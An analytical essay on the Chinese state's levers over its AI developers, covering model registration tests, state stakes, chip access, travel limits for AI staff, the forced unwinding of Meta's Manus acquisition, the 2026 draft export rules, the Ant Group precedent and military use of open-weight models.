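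Under a 2024 technical standard, the developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of harmless ones. People also check at least 4,000 random items of training data, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. The Financial Times reported that year that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others to see whether they fit "core socialist values". By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered.

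Registration gives the Chinese government routine authority over the release of AI models, which American officials had to improvise from export law in June 2026. It also gives Chinese officials some influence over training, because developers have to train their models to pass. But a company does not have to register a model that it uses only internally, so officials may learn little about the newest systems through registration.

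### Small shareholdings and scarce chips

The Chinese state sometimes takes a stake of about 1 per cent in a technology company's subsidiary, which gives it a board seat and a say over content. An investor backed by the internet regulator took such a stake in ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary in 2021 and appointed one of its three directors. It did the same at an Alibaba media subsidiary in January 2023, taking a similar stake. Officials designed these stakes to control news and video, and no public evidence connects any of them to a demand for an AI model. Other state investments look more like ordinary finance. In March 2025, funds backed by the city of Hangzhou put more than 1 billion yuan (about $137 million) into the developer Zhipu, now known as Z.ai.

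Officials can offer AI companies computing power or withhold it. Several cities give the companies vouchers for computing time, and national officials influence which foreign chips they buy. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 the internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

The newspaper had reported a month earlier that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training kept failing, even with Huawei engineers on site, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. The launch slipped by months. The report relied on anonymous sources, but if it is right, official pressure slowed one of China's best developers, and DeepSeek was able to stop training on Huawei's chips when that failed.

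### Limits on travel

Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026) reported that leading AI staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies needed official approval to go abroad. They included founders, researchers and executives, according to ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. China had long applied similar rules to some scientists and to senior staff at state companies. By late September, some spouses and children of the restricted AI staff also needed approval, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026). The number of people covered is unclear.

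Under separate border rules that took effect on September 15, officials can stop a citizen from leaving China after a breach of technology export rules that endangers industrial or technological security. The regulator said the border rules would not affect ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

### Unwinding the Manus sale

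Manus, a company that makes AI agents, started in Wuhan and Beijing and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion and said no Chinese owners would remain. China's commerce ministry announced an investigation in January. In March, officials barred two of the founders from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*.

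On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and told everyone involved to withdraw. Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). This was the first time China had ordered a completed deal to be unwound under its security review of foreign investment.

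*China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a note by the law firm O'Melveny, explains why officials probably chose the security review. Export and data rules would not have let them reverse a change of ownership. Competition law might have, but only after a long review, with evidence of harm to competition and published reasons. The security review let them act quickly, and their one-sentence order gave no explanation.

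Manus's early investors, including Tencent, planned to buy it back from Meta for $2 billion, and the company considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By September its founders were running it independently again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

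The state used coercion to stop a foreign company from owning Manus, but it did not take Manus for itself. This may later deter foreign investors and lead founders to leave China before they have built anything there for officials to claim.

### The export rules of October 2026

In July 2026, commerce ministry officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's best models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the officials also considered treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

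The draft that followed on October 16 was milder. It would control exports of 23 AI technologies but still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported. Installing a controlled model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export. Open-source releases would get licences automatically, almost as soon as the company applied, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). Companies had to register certain transfers immediately, before the rules were final. DeepSeek and MiniMax did so within a week, according to a state media account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

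The Chinese draft is more permissive about remote use than the American order of June 2026, which treated a foreigner's use of Anthropic's models as an export. The Chinese government can compel almost anything, but it chose a narrower rule, probably because its developers are winning foreign customers and it wants that to continue.

### What the Ant Group episode cost

Chinese officials have already seen that a less restrained approach can hurt investment. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. His payments and lending company, Ant Group, was about to raise at least $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators summoned him, and on November 3, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale.

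Regulators had good reason to worry that Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2 per cent of them on its own books, which left other lenders with most of the risk. But regulators had known this for some time, and the suspension looked to many investors like punishment for the speech.

The authorities then acted against other companies. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for stopping merchants from selling on rival platforms. In July officials ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it raised $4.4 billion in New York. They also barred companies that tutored children in school subjects from making a profit. Shares in one of these, TAL Education, fell about 70 per cent in a day when the news got out.

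The state got much of what it wanted. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and Ant paid a fine of nearly $1 billion that July. But Ant then valued itself at about $79 billion, roughly three-quarters less than the planned share sale had implied. Alibaba lost more than two-thirds of its market value in the two years after the speech. Pandemic lockdowns, a property slump and American threats to delist Chinese companies also hurt share prices, so nobody can say exactly how much of Alibaba's loss the crackdown caused. TAL's collapse is easier to attribute to the crackdown because it happened so quickly.

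Officials began promising support for technology companies in 2022, and the fine on Ant largely ended the campaign. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping met business leaders including Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Two months later the legislature passed a law to promote the private economy. The law did not give companies a way to enforce the Party's promises in court, and the Manus order surprised investors a year later.

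The damage was also less permanent than it looked in 2022. Open coercion cost investors a great deal of money, but Alibaba, the first big target, still became a leading AI developer. It led all Chinese companies in Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025.

### Is "steering" the right word?

The Cairo Review argues that the Chinese government steers its AI developers rather than seizing them, because seizure would destroy what makes them useful. The best labs need elite engineers, contact with researchers elsewhere, paying customers and freedom to experiment. The government would also gain little by owning a developer, since it can already influence one through licences, state contracts, shared computing and informal instructions.

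In this account, officials would consider harsher measures after a serious cyber or biological incident, in a war over Taiwan, or if an indispensable developer resisted them. Even then they would probably start with tighter licensing, compulsory access to models and more Party involvement in the company.

The retreat after the Ant affair and the automatic export licences both fit this account, but the travel limits fit it less well. If officials were mainly afraid of driving talent away, they would hardly make leading researchers ask permission for a trip. They seem to think they can keep the people already in China by force. That may work for a while, but a Chinese researcher in California deciding whether to go home now has to consider whether her children could travel.

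"Steering" is also too mild a word for some of what the government does. Officials can confine a lab's founders and cancel its sale while leaving it in private hands. There is no known case of the Chinese state expropriating a leading AI developer, so the claim is well supported as a description of ownership, but it is wrong if it means that officials mostly rely on persuasion.

### Military use of open-weight models

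China's armed forces use models from the country's AI labs, though the Cairo Review finds no evidence that the labs have been "deeply involved" in the military-industrial complex. In October 2025 Reuters described about a dozen military tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a combat-support vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's technology. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Tenders and prototypes show what the military wants to buy, but they do not prove that the systems work in combat.

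Both claims can be true, because DeepSeek publishes its weights, and an arms maker can adapt the model for the army without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. Foreign open-weight models can be adapted in the same way. In 2024 Chinese researchers, two of them from the army's main research academy, described a military intelligence tool built on Meta's open-weight model Llama, even though Meta's terms of use prohibited military applications.

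Evidence that the companies themselves help the military is weaker. The American official who accused DeepSeek in 2025 also said the company had provided services to military research institutions. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported a White House memo accusing Alibaba of giving the Chinese military technical support for operations against American targets. Alibaba called the accusation false, and the newspaper could not verify it.

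In September 2026, China's internet regulator opened an inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot after Anthropic accused them of secretly passing their users' questions to Claude, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Officials visited both companies and questioned executives and staff. They feared that sensitive military, police and business data had reached an American company, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). They thought such a leak might mean that soldiers or police officers were using the two companies' chatbots, or products built on them. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, notes that the inquiry did not focus on Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused of a larger campaign to copy Claude's abilities. The regulator therefore seems to have been more worried about Chinese data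 leaving the country than about Chinese companies acquiring American technology.

Open weights complicate the case for steering, because for many purposes the army already has the model and has nothing to seize. A better test would come if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights and one of them refused to supply the army. The October draft may point to more specialised systems, but it does not identify who builds them. It would ban exports of core technology from models trained on the state's most sensitive data and from agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

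### Open orders and secret ones

Chinese officials compel technology companies openly and fairly often when they want to prevent something, such as a share sale, a foreign takeover or the launch of an unregistered chatbot. There is no public case of them ordering an AI developer to hand over a closed model or to train one for the army.

The Chinese government may not have needed to compel developers. No leading Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused the military as Anthropic did, and a developer that expects to lose any dispute has little reason to start one. Some may also want the contracts. In 2025 researchers at Georgetown University found many private companies among the winners of the Chinese military's AI contracts, although state defence companies and research institutes were still the largest suppliers. These public tenders look more like buying than compulsion.

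But officials may also be giving such orders in secret. The intelligence law would forbid the developer to mention one, and public military tenders leave out classified work. Even less sensitive measures, such as the travel limits and the inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot, became known mostly through anonymous sources. In the United States, Hegseth's threats are in a court record because Anthropic could sue. A Chinese developer that received the same threat would probably comply, and outsiders would see only a company cooperating with its government.
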